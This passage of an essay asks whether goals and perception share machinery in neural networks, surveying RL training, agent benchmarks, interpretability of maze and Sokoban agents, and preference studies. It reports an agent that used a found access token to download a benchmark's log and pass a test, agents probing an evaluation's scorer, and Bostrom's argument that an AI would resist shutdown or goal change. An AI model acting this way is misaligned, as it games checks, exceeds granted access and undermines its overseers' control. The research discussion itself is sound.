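Here D measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the original's, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The solution gives each reply a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(score/β). Suppose the original model gives a vague reply 90% of the time and a helpful one 10% of the time, and their scores are 0 and 1. The helpful reply's probability rises to 23% if β is 1, and to more than 99.9% if β is 0.1. When β is 1, this is the calculation that control as inference uses to choose actions, with the language model's predictions as the starting probabilities.

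The K2 Team left the penalty out, so it isn't essential. For each task they had the model make a group of attempts, from 8 to 128 depending on the subject, and compared each score with the group's average:

A = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Apart from a correction for attempts made by slightly older versions of the model, the change in the weights is then

change in weights ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂(weights) × A

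This is AlphaGo's reinforcement rule with A in place of z, the result of the game. If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely, with A = 1.73, and those in the failures less likely, with A = −0.58. If all eight succeed, there is nothing to learn and the team discards the group. A resembles a reward prediction error, but the expected reward comes from the other attempts instead of a learned estimate V, so the agent needs no critic.

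The scorers varied with the task. When the model was learning to search, a language model compared its answer with the correct one. For work with tools, a program checked whether the database had ended up in the right state, and a language model graded the rest. The team trained five copies of the model on different kinds of work and then merged their weights into one model. Merging took a few minutes and was possible because the copies still had the same structure.

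### How much the reward added

Reinforcement learning raised the model's success on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, from 37.8% to 46.1%. The last round of fine-tuning on examples raised it to 70.2%. So most of the improvement on this benchmark came from learning to predict good behaviour rather than from reward.

The terminal used in this test sometimes stalls. Before reinforcement learning, the agent tried to interrupt whatever was running for at least five turns in a row in 12.9% of attempts. Afterwards the figure was still 11.6%, although the agent rarely repeated itself word for word. Fine-tuning brought the figure below 1%, and the agent learned to wait. In the fine-tuning examples, the demonstrator waited after 70% of the turns that left the screen unchanged. A sample of the earlier training data contained 446 such turns and no waits.

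The comparison is slightly unfair because the fine-tuning included this kind of terminal and the reinforcement learning didn't. The examples also had to come from something that was already good at the work, so imitation can pass competence on but doesn't explain where the first competent agent came from.

Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only selects among things a base model can already do. *Before They Can Solve* relies on a version of this idea, that a promising base model gives at least some probability to the behaviour that later training will favour. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, on tasks with many steps, trained models stayed ahead of their base models as both got more attempts at each task. This held under three different training algorithms. If training only selected among existing abilities, the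 base models should have caught up. Most of the models were small, with 4 or 8 billion weights.

That result doesn't prove that reinforcement learning created anything from nothing. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, which is too rare for any realistic number of attempts to reveal the ability. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. Repeatedly favouring the better of two familiar moves is a very good example of the biologist's few tweaks, and it can produce an agent that does things the original model almost never did.

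The layers don't always stay the same throughout training. *GLM-5* (2026), a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a 744-billion-weight model whose developers replaced its attention mechanism after mid-training. The new mechanism picks out the tokens likely to matter instead of comparing every token with all the earlier ones, which cut the computation for attention on long texts by a third to a half. The two versions performed equally well after fine-tuning on the same examples. The developers changed the architecture to reduce computation, then made the model an agent by training it on reasoning tasks, agent tasks and general tasks in turn.

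### The loop around the network

The remaining step is to add a harness, a program outside the network that runs the model's commands and then calls the model again. The model's memory is also text, either the log so far or notes it has saved to a file.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay on AI risk, uses a thought experiment to show how little it may take to turn a predictor into an agent. Someone asks a pure text predictor for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. It replies with a program a few lines long, which asks the same model for ideas, asks it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The goal is a phrase that the program inserts into each request. The model itself has no wish for paperclips, but running the program would still start an agent. The essay then imagines the program growing into a self-improving swarm, which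 assumes that a lot of unsupervised code would work. The more modest claim, that a short program can make a predictor act, holds up well, since the harnesses of 2026 are loops of this kind.

The paperclip program is also quite close to the "normal programming" that Alexander's engineer expected, but it is so short that it hardly counts as a novel architecture.

Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* sets a higher standard, under which an agent needs a standing reward signal instead of frozen weights, a persistent state in which to pursue its objectives, and a way to bring the world closer to how it would like it to be. Files and tools now provide the last two, at least in a basic form. Most language-model agents still have no reward signal while they work. AlphaGo's policy network had none after training either, yet it played Go very well.

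An agent can also respond to failure without a reward, because the failure appears in the text it reads. Qin and colleagues found that after a failed test, the base version of the model MiMo-V2.5 revised its code properly 28% of the time, and the fully trained version 57%. The two versions used different harnesses, so the comparison is rough. But the agent was adjusting its actions to changing circumstances while its weights stayed the same. With fixed weights, however, it can't learn lastingly from the experience, as a rat does after one bad meal.

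### Models that move robots

A robot needs movements, which ordinary text doesn't contain. For several years, researchers have trained networks to predict actions. Decision Transformer (2021) predicted an agent's next action from its past and a target score, and Gato (2022) used one set of weights to chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. RT-2 (2023) took a model that could answer questions about pictures and fine-tuned it to output arm movements as tokens. It divided each direction of movement into 256 steps. If the arm could move 10 centimetres either way, one step would be about 0.8 millimetres.

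Models like RT-2 are called vision-language-action models, and some of the leading ones from 2025 add a smaller network to control movement. The company Physical Intelligence built π0.5 from a vision-language model and a smaller transformer, the "action expert", which turns the larger network's internal state into smooth movements. Robots running π0.5 tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though not reliably. Helix, from the robot maker Figure, combines a 7-billion-weight network that interprets the scene several times a second with an 80-million-weight network that adjusts the robot's upper body 200 times a second.

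These designs give the engineer a separate part for action but not for motivation. The small network works out how to move the robot's hand, but the goal, such as clearing the table, still comes from a person. The two parts are separate largely because a big network is too slow to control a wrist. Both are transformers, and engineers can train them together.

Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, from late 2025, added something closer to motivation. People marked the robot's attempts at tasks such as making coffee as successes or failures. A second, smaller vision-language network learned from these labels to estimate how much longer the robot would need to finish the task. The team then labelled each recorded movement according to whether it had gone better than that estimate, trained the robot's model to predict movements with their labels, and had it generate movements labelled as better. The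 company reported that this more than doubled the robot's output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. Like Decision Transformer, the method turns reward back into prediction, but the reward still depends on people judging whether the robot succeeded.

Some researchers think robots will need a more thorough redesign. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Brain* that existing robot controllers adapt poorly to unfamiliar surroundings, and propose a brain-inspired system with separate modules for sensing, for perception and action, for memory, and for hardware and software. Their criticism is fair, but they offer a survey and a plan, and haven't shown that these modules would do better than a single network with more varied training.

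### One network or two

A more direct test of shared machinery is to build the same agent twice, once with a shared network and once with separate ones. Many reinforcement learners have both an actor and a critic (which estimates V), and both must process the same input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual compromise, a shared trunk of layers that splits into two small outputs. Sharing saves computation and can help both learn useful features. It can also cause interference, because weight changes that improve the critic may make the actor worse.

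In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues, and separately Roberta Raileanu and Rob Fergus, found that agents with separate networks learned from less experience and did better on unfamiliar game levels. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues investigated why in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

They give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only needs to detect whether the current part is defective, while the critic needs the number of parts left. If each correct decision earns 1 point and five parts remain, a perfect inspector's expected score is 5 points, whether or not the current part is defective. A network that kept only what the critic needs would lose the information about defects that the actor needs.

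The researchers then trained agents on a set of 16 video games and measured what the networks had learned. Compared with a shared network, a separate actor carried 20% less information about which level of the game the agent was in and 23% more about which action it had just taken. A separate critic carried 35% more information about the level and 48% less about the action. The actor's reduced information about levels helps to explain the poor results with unfamiliar levels, since an actor that recognises individual levels can memorise what to do in each one. The benefit of separation didn't come only from adding weights, because the agent with two networks beat a shared network four times its size.

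The actor and critic still influenced each other after the split. The critic's estimates determine which actions the actor learns to repeat, and this led the agent to collect experience that suited the critic. In most cases, the agent performed worse as a result.

The results favour separate wiring for two jobs that both belong to motivation in a broad sense, so they aren't quite evidence for separating perception from wanting. They also aren't evidence against shared components, because the actor and the critic used the same kind of network. Separation doesn't always help, either. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, combined the policy and value networks into one. This made it slightly worse at predicting expert moves but about 600 rating points stronger at Go, which should be enough to win about 97% of games against the version with separate networks. In Go, the facts that make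 a move good are largely the ones that determine who is winning, so the two jobs may interfere with each other less.

In DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, a world model learns to compress what the agent sees and to predict what will happen next, including the reward. A separate actor and critic take the world model's summary as input and learn from sequences of events that it simulates. The system learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It also collected diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a long chain of steps such as making the right tools, without any human examples. Its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct what it saw, and much less on letting the reward shape its perception. Dreamer is closer to Byrnes's picture of the brain than to either of Alexander's characters, because one perceptual system serves two fairly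 small learners and the reward comes from the game.

### How far agents have come

The research organisation METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can do, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. The tasks are mostly in software, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. It also reports that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

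These numbers are less exact than they look. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short to measure them. An agent with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take a person 16 hours. The figure doesn't mean that the agent works for 16 hours or can be trusted with two days of someone's job. Deep Dish adds that METR's tasks differ systematically from real ones and agents do worse on messier tasks, though they have been improving on those too.

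Even with these caveats, the trend is strong evidence against the claim that a trained predictor can't pursue a goal over many steps. Deep Dish gave the example of agents that could work for hours but still struggled to order a burrito, and agents still have weaknesses of this sort. *K2-Horizon* compares eight open and closed models on two sets of agent tasks, AutomationBench and Apex-Agents, and none scored above 35% on either. The comparison leaves out the strongest closed models, which would presumably do better. The K2 Team also found that training on long tasks made their small models prone to repeating themselves endlessly, and had to add another stage of training to correct this.

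Some successes are also suspect. The K2 Team had another AI model review the 500 Terminal-Bench attempts that their largest model had passed, and it flagged 24 of them as cheating. In one, the agent had to recover records from an encrypted database log, but opening the database deleted the log. The agent found an access token on the machine, looked up the benchmark's own repository on GitHub, downloaded a fresh copy of the log and decrypted it. This defeated the purpose of the test, but the agent had kept to its objective after an unexpected setback, which is what agency means here, whether or not the objective was its own.

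### Rewards from outside, goals from text

The engineer can object that none of these systems supplied its own reward. People ranked the replies, labelled the robot's attempts and wrote the tests for the databases. Where a language model did the grading, someone had given it the correct answer or a list of criteria. An animal has no one to do this for it, and the engineer's question is about whatever does the grading inside the animal.

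I think that objection succeeds against the claim that prediction alone generates values, but it is weaker against the claim that a predictor can be adapted into an agent. The agent needs the reward while its weights are changing, but afterwards it can work for hours without it. A language model with a different final layer can do the scoring, so the reward doesn't have to come from an unusual kind of machine. The scorer does need the right criteria, but that is a problem about content more than architecture.

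A harder objection for the biologist to answer is that language models are the wrong test case. Alexander asked in 2016 about networks that recognise images, and a photograph of a dog contains very little about what anyone wants. Text often describes people wanting things, making plans and explaining why they gave up. To predict the next line of an argument or the next command in a terminal, a network has to learn how goals lead to actions. The people who wrote the text had already combined perception with motivation. When such a network becomes an agent with little extra training, that may be better evidence about the text than about how perception relates to motivation.

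Qin and colleagues' results fit this objection. Their model improved most when records of agents at work were added to its training data, even though the learning rule and the layers stayed the same. The objection also applies to vision-language-action models, because they retain what they learned from language training about tables and dishes and why people clear them.

Systems that learn only from images and reward offer a cleaner test, and DeepMind published one in 2015, before Alexander wrote his post. The program learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, without text or examples of human play. It used a convolutional network, like the image recognisers of the time, but its outputs estimated the future reward from each joystick movement. On 29 of 49 games, it scored more than three quarters of what a professional games tester did. Although the network started from random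 weights and was not converted from a finished recogniser, the experiment showed that components and wiring suited to recognition can also support choosing actions when the game's score provides the training signal.

DreamerV3 has since shown the same thing in far harder games, using a world model that learns mainly by predicting its inputs. The Atari program also failed when it had no usable reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb down ladders, jump a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything. The program almost never got that far by chance, so it had almost no reward to learn from, and its final score was zero.

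## Whether trained networks have goals, and where in the network they lie

Saying that DeepMind's Atari program wanted points could mean only that it behaved as if it had that goal. It could also mean that some internal state represented the goal and drove the program's choices, or that the program cared about points. People who argue about whether AI systems have goals often conflate these claims, although each requires different evidence.

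Researchers can test whether a system behaves as if it had a goal by changing its starting position or putting obstacles in its way, then seeing whether it still reaches the same outcome. They can test whether an internal state drives that behaviour by finding activity in the network that corresponds to the goal, altering it, and seeing whether the system pursues something else. It is harder to test whether the system cares about the outcome. If it did, it should at least work harder when that outcome is at stake, including in situations unlike the one that first revealed the preference. Kiefer would ask for more, since he doubts that a digital computer can value anything, and behavioural experiments can't settle that.

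Only an internal state has a location in the network, so that claim bears most directly on whether wanting and perceiving share machinery.

### Getting past obstacles

In 2023, language models were poor at long projects and didn't seem to want much. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2023), argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that these were more or less the same fact. The world is large and full of surprises, so any plan for a difficult project will have to change. To finish the project, a system has to notice each setback, find a way around it and return to the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what happens inside the system. He writes that nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk that way about one that spat out oranges, crawled to the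 pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

He adds that the system's target can differ from the one it was trained on. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but they came to want good meals, warmth and admiring friends. When people invented birth control, it became clear that leaving descendants had never been their goal.

In the discussion under the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system can be good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X. It may answer the same question about Y equally well. Language models already suggest ways around obstacles when a prompt calls for them. Christiano argued that if a new prompt is enough to change what a system pursues, the system doesn't want things in the sense that worries people about AI. He expected a system that earns high reward in many different contexts to end up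 wanting reward, or something correlated with it, but he saw no special connection between such wanting and long tasks.

Defenders of Soares quoted his earlier reply that nobody can write out a full plan for a complicated project in advance. A chess adviser who had to list every move before the game would need a branch for each possible reply, and the list would soon be impossibly long, so the adviser has to stay and react to each position. Another reader answered that one can ask for a good next action at every step. If a person rated an AI's work an hour at a time, the AI might also learn to do whatever looks good to the rater and never acquire a goal that spans the next six months.

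This exchange suggests that the goal may lie outside the network, as it did in the paperclip program. The program and model together would want paperclips in Soares's sense, but that goal would not be in the model's weights. A chess program's goal is also narrow. As one reader pointed out, the program does nothing to stop an opponent from flipping over the board.

Soares seems right about behaviour, though largely because of how he defines wanting. A critical reviewer under the post, apparently Steven Byrnes, calls the point useful but obvious. An investor who complains that language models don't pursue long projects on their own and a safety researcher who is relieved by it have made the same observation. The reviewer also points out that an AI could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and that the second desire could override the first when they conflict.

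Some indirect evidence links adaptability to success on longer tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Scores on an adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, at r = 0.95. But models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, so general ability could explain much of the correlation.

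An incident in July 2026 fits the other half of Soares's argument, that a system's target may differ from the intended one. METR investigated OpenAI agents' behaviour during a cybersecurity evaluation and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to get the answer keys. Christiano's view, that training on reward produces an interest in whatever goes with reward, would also lead us to expect this. The incident is evidence about what the agents' behaviour was aimed at, but it doesn't show whether any part of the network held that aim.

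### Trying and being able

A system may miss a target because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

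goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing at random gives 15 cm on average, a model that made full use of its measuring skill would reach 18 cm, and this one reaches 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gains 2 of the 3 cm that its skill could add over random choice. A less skilled model can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

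Because it is hard to know what a model could have done, the researchers broke each task into parts and tested the parts separately. In the tower task, a model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had an error of about 10%. The researchers first asked the model for the height of a single block and recorded the error in its answer. Then they simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and carrying out a plan despite random mishaps and distracting passages from Wikipedia.

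Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. GPT-4o carried out plans almost perfectly as a separate exercise but did no better than other models when the plan was part of a longer task. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests a fairly stable trait. This ranking also roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling a model to "really go for it" only partly closed the gap between its performance on separate exercises and on longer tasks.

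The results date from the spring of 2025, when the best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, already came close to full marks. Everitt and colleagues left out the reasoning models of the time because those models often made up the environment's replies. The tasks also measure only how well a model pursues a goal in its prompt. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, for example, so a model that measures each block only once might be pursuing brevity. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model lacks goals.

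The study shows that a language model can have the ability to do a task but not make the effort. This matters to the engineer's argument because a network with every ability a task requires might still fail at it. But since a sentence in the prompt could change the model's effort, the result gives little reason to look for a missing motivational part.

### Preferences that fit together

Prompts can't easily reveal what a model would favour if nobody gave it a goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, approached this by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. There were 500 outcomes in all, and the models had to answer A or B. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and fitted a score to every outcome. Under their formula,

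p(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

Here μ is the average value of an outcome to the model, σ² is how much that value varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. With variances of 2, the figure falls to 69%.

Arbitrary choices would fit such a formula badly. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. More capable models had more coherent preferences, and their preferences were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to similar training data. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.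 Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The forced choice has attracted the most criticism. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked to state their preferences, the models chose one of these neutral options between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A ranking built from forced answers could therefore be partly a product of the question, but not of chance, since random answers don't produce rankings without cycles.

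A model's answers also depend on how a question is worded and presented. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that models answer the same moral scenario inconsistently when it is rephrased, which a test with only one phrasing would miss. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, which found that measures of a model's cultural values shift with the format and phrasing of the questions. Mazeika's group dealt with one such problem by presenting each pair of options in both orders, so that a model that always answers A is scored as indifferent. Under this method, a preference that changes when the outcome itself is reworded would still count as a preference.

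A sharper test is whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote six variations on each, three with less of whatever made it attractive and three with more. They had models choose between each of the seven versions and the same 30 other outcomes. If a model would choose a drug that eases a disease over a new city park, it should also choose one that cures the disease. As the drug improves, the share of trials in which the model picks it should never fall.

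Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 kept the order intact in only 41.3% of comparisons, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did so in 54.1%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.6% and 74.3%. The smaller model was more coherent in both conditions, contrary to the idea that coherence simply grows with scale.

The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, because one dip anywhere in a six-step series fails the whole series. If the steps were independent, a model that got each one right 95% of the time would pass only 74% of the time. A pass rate of 41.3% would correspond to about 86% per step, which still means many mistakes about which drug is better. Mazeika and colleagues had shown that the answers to a fixed list of questions fit together, but Ajayi's group showed that this consistency does not guarantee values that carry over to new questions.

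### Offering a model what it prefers

If a model cares about an outcome, a chance to bring it about should improve its work. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first ranked each model's preferences among outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities or adopting various policies. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing, so the preferences were coherent by Mazeika's standard.

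The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other models compared the two resulting pieces without seeing what the sponsor would fund.

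The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is not reliably better than chance. No single model did reliably better on any single task when writing for the preferred outcome.

The models could have done better, because when they were urged to try hard, their work won 76.8% of comparisons. When the model was told it was a "world-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one, its work won 61.2%. The promised consequences also had some effect. When the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, the model's work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for no cause. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

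The drop in quality for harmful causes is some evidence that the models believed in the sponsor, which makes disbelief a less likely explanation for the null result. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The preferences therefore seem to affect choices that resemble the original questions, but not to make a model work harder on an unrelated task, the way hunger makes a rat press a lever.

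These results count against the claim that language models care about the outcomes they rank highly, at least in the ordinary sense in which caring motivates work. The models could still have other kinds of internal goals. A model that tries harder when prompted to may have a state that represents the task and drives the effort, but only examining the network could show that.

### A mouse and its cheese

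Behaviour is also a poor guide to internal goals because different goals can produce the same behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system with the wrong internal objective may still seem competent and helpful, since helpfulness can serve that objective too. In a harmless example, a maze-solving network learned to reach a piece of cheese that, throughout training, lay somewhere in the top right corner of the maze. A network with the goal of reaching the cheese would have done as well in training as one with the goal of reaching the corner.

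*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines what this network did when the cheese was elsewhere. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, it went to the cheese 71.4% of the time. The researchers could predict its choice in 82.4% of mazes from three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes divided. Straight-line distance mattered even when the number of steps was the same, so the network was more likely to go to cheese just behind a wall than to cheese that was as many steps away but farther in a straight line. The network seems to have had two goals, and what it saw affected which one it pursued.

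The team then looked for the cheese goal inside the network, which had 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. About halfway through, the network represented the maze as 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid out like a map. In 11 of the channels, the high numbers followed the cheese when someone moved it. The researchers replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

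Mini and colleagues could also redirect the network by raising one number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage. The network then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that number. Some places were harder to send it to, especially those far from its usual path to the top right. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. They describe the goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable".

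The channels form a distinct group, but they lie in the middle of an ordinary visual network and represent where something is. One can therefore describe the experiment as a change in perception. If someone convinces a hungry man that the cake is in the garage, he will go there, but his appetite hasn't changed. Similarly, the edit gave the network a false location for the cheese, which it treated as real, but didn't make it seek a different kind of object.

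The cheese channels are part of a goal because later layers turn a high number at some location into moves towards it. A network trained to avoid cheese might have very similar channels with different connections leading out of them. If the network has a desire, it would then lie in the connections as much as in the activity. Junker and colleagues made the same point about preferences in active inference.

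### Plans on a map of the board

The puzzle game Sokoban rewards thinking ahead, because the player pushes boxes onto marked targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced an agent in 2019 that plays it well, even though it has no built-in world model or planning module. The agent is a convolutional network with memory that updates its internal state three times before each move.

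In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether the agent had learned to plan or just had good habits. They define planning as forming sequences of possible actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result.

Each of the three layers of the agent's internal state has 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. The researchers trained simple formulas, called linear probes, to predict two things from the numbers for a single square: from which direction, if any, the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction, if any, the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network had computed this information. Together, the probes' answers for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

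These routes grew over time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at once. When a short route turned out to be blocked, the agent abandoned it for a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 more updates, the plan that the probes read matched its later actions more closely.

To show that the agent used the plan, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of puzzles about its own path, depending on which layer they edited. In puzzles about the path of a box, the edits worked 56% to 81% of the time. Adding random patterns of similar size worked about 30% of the time or less. The plan that the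 probes read from the network also changed after the edits.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI (2025) partly reverse-engineered a similar network. They found that it stores future moves in particular channels of its internal state. The connections between these channels encode how each action changes a position, which makes them part of a learned world model. These connections extend a route one square at a time. At an obstacle, the channels take negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps so another route can form.

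Here too, certain channels specialise, but they share a map with everything else the network represents about the board. The plan for a square is in the numbers for that square, in all three layers. This network developed something like LeCun's actor and world model in one set of recurrent layers, with reward as its training signal. The design helped, since repeated updates and a grid of numbers that matches the board suit this kind of puzzle. Bush's team also found evidence of planning in another kind of network, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

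The edits changed the agent's route but not its goal, since it still put every box on a target. These experiments found a goal if anything that guides action counts as one, but they didn't find what makes the agent plan to put boxes on targets.

### Estimates of success in language models

Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report that a small fraction of a language model's neurons carries most of its information about reward, such as whether its answer will be correct. The activity of some of these, which they call value neurons, predicts how well the model will do from the current point. The activity of others, which they call dopamine neurons by analogy with the brain, tracks how this prediction changes from one step to the next.

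If the value neurons' estimate of the chance of solving a maths problem rises from 40% to 70% after a good step, the reward prediction error is 0.3. Xu and Yuksekgonul found that the value neurons were robust across data sets and models, and they report causal evidence that these neurons encode information about reward. They also used the dopamine neurons to guide a search for better answers.

Part of the resemblance to the brain comes from the choice of names. A network can contain an accurate forecast of success without favouring success, just as a football fan can estimate both teams' chances without supporting either. The forecast becomes part of a motive when something uses it to choose. In the search for better answers, the researchers added the step that used it that way.

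The work of Mazeika and colleagues needs the same caution. They could predict how a model would rank two outcomes from its internal activity as it read about each one, and in larger models this worked almost as well as fitting scores to the choices themselves. This shows that the ordinary hidden layers contain the information, but not that the model uses it, and Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that for many purposes it doesn't. Mazeika's group also altered one model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change extended to new scenarios. This is evidence that preferences can change together, which would be less likely if they were separate opinions, but it doesn't show where in the network they lie.

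### What the networks share

In these networks, goal-related activity was concentrated in small specialised groups, such as 11 channels out of 128 or a sparse set of neurons. The groups lay within layers that also represented the maze, the board or the text, rather than in a separate motivational module, and were made of the same kind of units as their neighbours. Training had produced them without an engineer designing them. A neuroscientist who found such groups in an animal might call them areas or cell populations.

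This evidence supports the biologist's view of components and wiring. It also shows a closer kind of sharing, in which the same map represents where things are and where to go. The cheese channels represent both, and the Sokoban network stores its future moves square by square on its picture of the board. Brain-wide recordings had suggested something similar in mice, but researchers could seldom tell whether a widespread signal affected behaviour. In the two game-playing networks, researchers could edit the signal and watch the behaviour change.

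These studies don't weaken the engineer's argument about the source of the training signal. None of them found a part of a network that determines what counts as good, as the AgRP neurons help to do for a hungry mouse. The maze network didn't need one, because the game had supplied the reward during training and its effects remained in the weights. When the cheese was placed away from the corner, nothing inside the network could indicate whether the reward had been for reaching the cheese or the corner.

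## What each answer implies for aligning AI

Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue what people intend. Whether motivation and perception share the same machinery matters for alignment because it affects how an AI gets its goals and whether engineers could build a very capable AI without any. Alexander had this in mind in 2016 when he questioned Bostrom's picture of AI.

### Intelligence with any goal

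In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligent machine might want only to calculate more digits of pi, or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, so the thesis could hold even if a fully rational being would find sand-counting pointless. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

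Even a dull goal could be dangerous, because agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. For example, a machine whose goal is to count sand can't do so while it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep itself running. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would count less sand if it had a different one.

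The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom noted that a possible combination might still be hard to build. So the thesis could be true whether the biologist or the engineer is right. Their dispute matters more for his claim that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That is plausible if programmers write the goal as code. If a network has to learn its goal from examples, counting sand is not obviously easier to learn than being helpful, and in either case the network may learn a slightly different goal from the one intended.

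### What Alexander inferred from better perception

Alexander thought an AI might learn morality much as a child learns the category "bird". A parent points out a sparrow and a raven, and the child can soon recognise an ostrich as a bird without being given a definition. Adults also tell children that hitting is bad and sharing is good, and the children extend these examples to other cases. The usual objection was that an AI might learn that happiness is good and then forcibly inject everyone with heroin. Alexander replied that people don't draw that conclusion. He said he didn't know why, and suggested that researchers find out what makes a classifier generalise as people do.

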